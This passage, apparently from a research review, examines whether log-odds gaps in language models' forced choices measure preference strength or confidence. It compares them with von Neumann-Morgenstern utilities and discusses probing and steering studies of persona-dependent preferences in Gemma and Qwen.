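Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two US cities has more people, using the same format as for the pedestrians. If a model gives New York a probability of 0.99 over Denver, the log-odds gap is 4.6, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns many such gaps into a score for each city. These scores reflect what the model has learned about population and how sure it is, so nobody would call them utilities. But nothing in the logits or the fit distinguishes them from scores for portfolios.

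Confidence can also determine the gap when the question does concern a preference. Suppose a model cares only about saving as many lives as possible and must choose between two vaccination programmes:

- In one prompt, programme A saves 101 lives and programme B saves 100.
- In another, the evidence leaves a 60% chance that A saves 1,000 more lives than B, and a 40% chance that B saves 1,000 more than A.

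The expected advantage of A is one life in the first prompt and 200 lives in the second. But if the model's probability of choosing A equals its confidence that A is better, that probability is close to 1 in the first prompt and only 0.60 in the second, where the logits for A and B differ by about 0.4.

Changing 1,000 to 10 in the second prompt would test whether the gap measures preference strength or confidence. The expected advantage would fall from 200 lives to 2, while the chance that A is better would stay at 60%. The gap should shrink if it measures preference strength and stay at 0.4 if it measures confidence. Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities separately from its decision, which could help with questions whose evidence is less explicit.

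Another reason to take this objection seriously is that language models are first trained to predict text, and the best prediction gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs. A probability of 0.99 for one of two desserts could therefore mean that 99% of writers would pick it, even if each of them liked it only slightly more than the other. Later training changes these probabilities, but it doesn't necessarily make them measure strength of preference.

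Confidence and strength often go together, since large differences are usually easier to be sure about. A scale built from the gaps may therefore look sensible on ordinary questions but be wrong on unusual ones, such as those about a trivial but certain improvement or a large but doubtful one.

### Two kinds of cardinal utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal utility from choices between gambles. Their method gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. An outcome in between has utility p if the chooser is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the chooser satisfies certain consistency conditions, these utilities predict its choices between all other gambles on the same outcomes.

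A scale built from log-odds gaps measures something else, namely how reliably the model picks one option over another. The two can disagree completely about distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model prefers $100 to $10 by 2 logits, and $1,000 to $100 also by 2 logits. Suppose also that it always favours the gamble with the highest average payout. Setting $10 to 0 and $1,000 to 1 gives:

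| Scale | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From log-odds gaps | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| From gambles | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |

The model now chooses between a sure $100 and a gamble with a 20% chance of $1,000 and an 80% chance of $10. The gamble pays $208 on average, so the model takes it. Someone who used the log-odds scale would calculate an expected utility of 0.20 for the gamble and 0.50 for the sure $100, and predict that the model takes the $100.

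The log-odds scale is accurate for the sure sums, and it can also include the gamble, at the position of a sure $208. It fails only when someone calculates a gamble's value by averaging the values of its prizes. Forced choices between certain outcomes can't reveal this failure, because both scales rank the three sums in the same order.

Lottery data would show whether the two scales agree. A researcher could offer the model a choice between a sure $100 and a gamble that pays either $1,000 or $10, and vary the probability of the $1,000 until the log-odds gap, corrected for order, is zero. That probability is the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility of $100. It depends only on where the gap changes sign, so the researcher doesn't need the logistic curve or the scale factor. After repeating this for many outcomes, the researcher could plot one scale against the other. A straight line would justify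 using the log-odds scale for gambles, and Mazeika and colleagues' lottery check suggests that the more capable models may come close to a straight line.

Shubatt and Yang show that the method used to find a point of indifference affects the result. When people state the sure amount that is as good as a gamble, they tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. When they instead state the probability that makes a gamble as good as a sure amount, the pattern reverses. Shubatt and Yang explain both patterns by a pull towards the middle of the range of answers people see. In their theory, a direct choice between two options is noisy but doesn't have this bias. Researchers who study language models should therefore use direct choices and check that they get the same utilities whether they vary the money or the probability.

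The portfolio experiment is a special case because portfolios with uncertain returns are gambles. Buchanan and Foster's equation, V = μ − βR, is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return. The degree of risk aversion, β, determines which portfolios the model should rank as equal, so a researcher could estimate β from those points of indifference alone. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion therefore rely less on the size of the gaps than a claim about preference strength would.

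Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester identified a problem with estimating risk aversion from noisy choices. In some standard utility functions for money, the difference in expected utility between a safe and a risky option shrinks towards zero as risk aversion becomes extreme. If the noise stays the same, an extremely cautious chooser would pick between them almost at random. The same choice probability could therefore indicate either mild or extreme caution. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by using an equation in which the utility difference changes linearly with β.

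### Comparing one model with another

The measured scale factors differ about 38-fold between models, so a larger gap in one model than in another does not imply a stronger preference. The same problem affects trends across models. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more confident preferences and fewer cycles, and conclude that preferences become more complete and more transitive as models get larger.

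A larger scale factor could produce both trends without any change in values. Suppose a model prefers a to b by 1 logit, b to c by 1, and a to c by 2. If a researcher samples one answer for each pair, the three answers form a cycle about 13% of the time. Tripling the scale factor widens the gaps to 3, 3 and 6 and reduces the cycle rate to 0.4%, although the underlying utilities are the same. Greater consistency matters in its own right, but it is not evidence that the larger model cares more about any of the outcomes.

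Ratios of gaps within each model are more comparable across models than the gaps themselves, because the scale factor cancels. Suppose model 1 has a gap of 4 logits between two medical outcomes and 2 between two financial ones, while model 2 has gaps of 0.4 and 0.1. The medical difference is worth twice the financial one in model 1 and four times in model 2, although both of model 2's gaps are smaller. This comparison still requires a constant scale factor within each model. If model 2 distinguishes the medical outcomes more easily than the financial ones, the ratio of four overstates the relative value of the medical difference.

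### Whose preference the gap expresses

A language model can play many characters, or personas, and a single instruction can change which options it chooses. The default helpful assistant is also a persona, created by developers through training. A forced choice shows what the model picks in one persona, but can't show whether that choice reflects values shared across personas.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for an answer inside two models, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.5 (122 billion). They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, using a pool of 6,000 tasks, and fitted a Thurstonian utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations that predicts a task's utility:

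û = w · x + b

Here x is the model's activations after it has read the task, and w and b are the learned weights and constant. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left an entire topic out of the training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe on the output of a separate text-analysis model did worse, so the tasks' subject matter does not fully explain the result.

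The probe reads the activations for one task at a time, a measurement that behaviour alone can't provide. The ease of a comparison depends on both options, but the model computes these activations without seeing an alternative. The result is therefore evidence that the model has something like a separate value for each option before it compares them. But the probe learned to predict utilities fitted to choices, so any distortion in the distances between those utilities would also affect its predictions.

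To test whether the activations influence choices, the researchers steered Gemma by adding a multiple of w to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Over 150 pairs, each in both orders, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative multiple to about 0.99 at the most positive. Steering with a random vector of the same size had no effect.

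The experiments with personas used the same probe, trained only on the default assistant. The utilities of one persona, a cruel character named Damien Kross, correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. The probe's predictions for this persona correlated with his own utilities at 0.24, which is weak but positive. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, that correlation should have been close to −0.15. Steering also worked in all six other personas, moving the average choice probability from about 0.05 to 0.95.

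Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single hidden character behind all the personas. When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its errors leaned towards the persona it was trained on, not consistently towards the assistant. The personas seem to share part of a mechanism for evaluating options but favour different things. A measured utility therefore describes a model in a particular persona, and an evaluation with no instructions describes the default assistant.

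How much of the preference representation is shared across personas is uncertain. The ICML 2026 conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes it as "largely shared across personas", but the current version of the paper claims only that some preference information transfers. Two results on Qwen support the more cautious wording. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering barely affected Qwen's choices, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. When the researchers created a sadistic persona through further training rather than an instruction, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with that persona's utilities.

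The probe does not resolve the objection about confidence either. Its scores for true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues present this as evidence that the probe generalises beyond tasks, but the probe's direction could also represent a broader kind of approval that covers correct answers as well as attractive options. They cite earlier work on a Qwen 2.5 model that found a single direction controlling judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

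### Choosing as if, and having a utility

A model chooses as if it had a utility function when some set of numbers reproduces its choices. Economists have exact tests for this claim about behaviour. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases under different budgets fits a well-behaved utility function exactly when the purchases satisfy a consistency condition. The proof requires no assumption about what happens inside the buyer.

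Chawla and colleagues explicitly adopt this reading, using "preferences" to mean that a model's behaviour fits a set of orderings and making no claim about the mechanism. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) similarly defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. It tested twenty models from ten providers and found that all twenty had similar preferences. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose, which rules out the objection that their choices were only hypothetical, but the results are still evidence only about behaviour.

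To support the claim that a model chooses as if it were maximizing utility, fitted utilities must predict new choices, including choices with the options swapped and the question reworded. Claims about how much more the model prefers one option to another also require utility differences that add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Claims about gambles require data on choices between lotteries. Because results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject, the survey recommends treating these tests as diagnostics of a trained system rather than as evidence of a stable utility function that measures welfare.

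The realist claim is that a model has a utility, an internal quantity that represents how good each option is and helps cause the model's choice. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards this view when they describe coherent utilities as "emergent value systems". Many different mechanisms could produce the same choices, so predicting choices accurately is not enough to establish the claim. Researchers would also need to find a quantity inside the model that it computes for each option, that changes when its evaluation of the option changes, and that alters its choices when they intervene on it.

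Gilg and colleagues provide some of each kind of evidence for Gemma. The probe's scores changed with Gemma's preferences, for example after the instruction "you adore cheese", and steering changed its choices. But removing the probe's direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, while removing a random direction sometimes changed as many as a quarter. Gemma can evidently choose without this direction, perhaps because several others carry the same information. The experiments support the view that Gemma has an internal evaluation that can control its choices, but not that all its choices depend on a single quantity.

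A realist claim about preference strength would need still more evidence, because the internal quantity would have to match the distances between utilities. When Gemma was steered on pairs of harmless tasks, subtracting enough of the direction from one task made the model avoid it completely, but adding the direction gave only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already valued most harmless tasks highly, so there was little room for an increase. A researcher could test the distances by adding the direction in equal steps to tasks across the whole range of utilities and checking whether each step changes the log-odds gap by the same amount.
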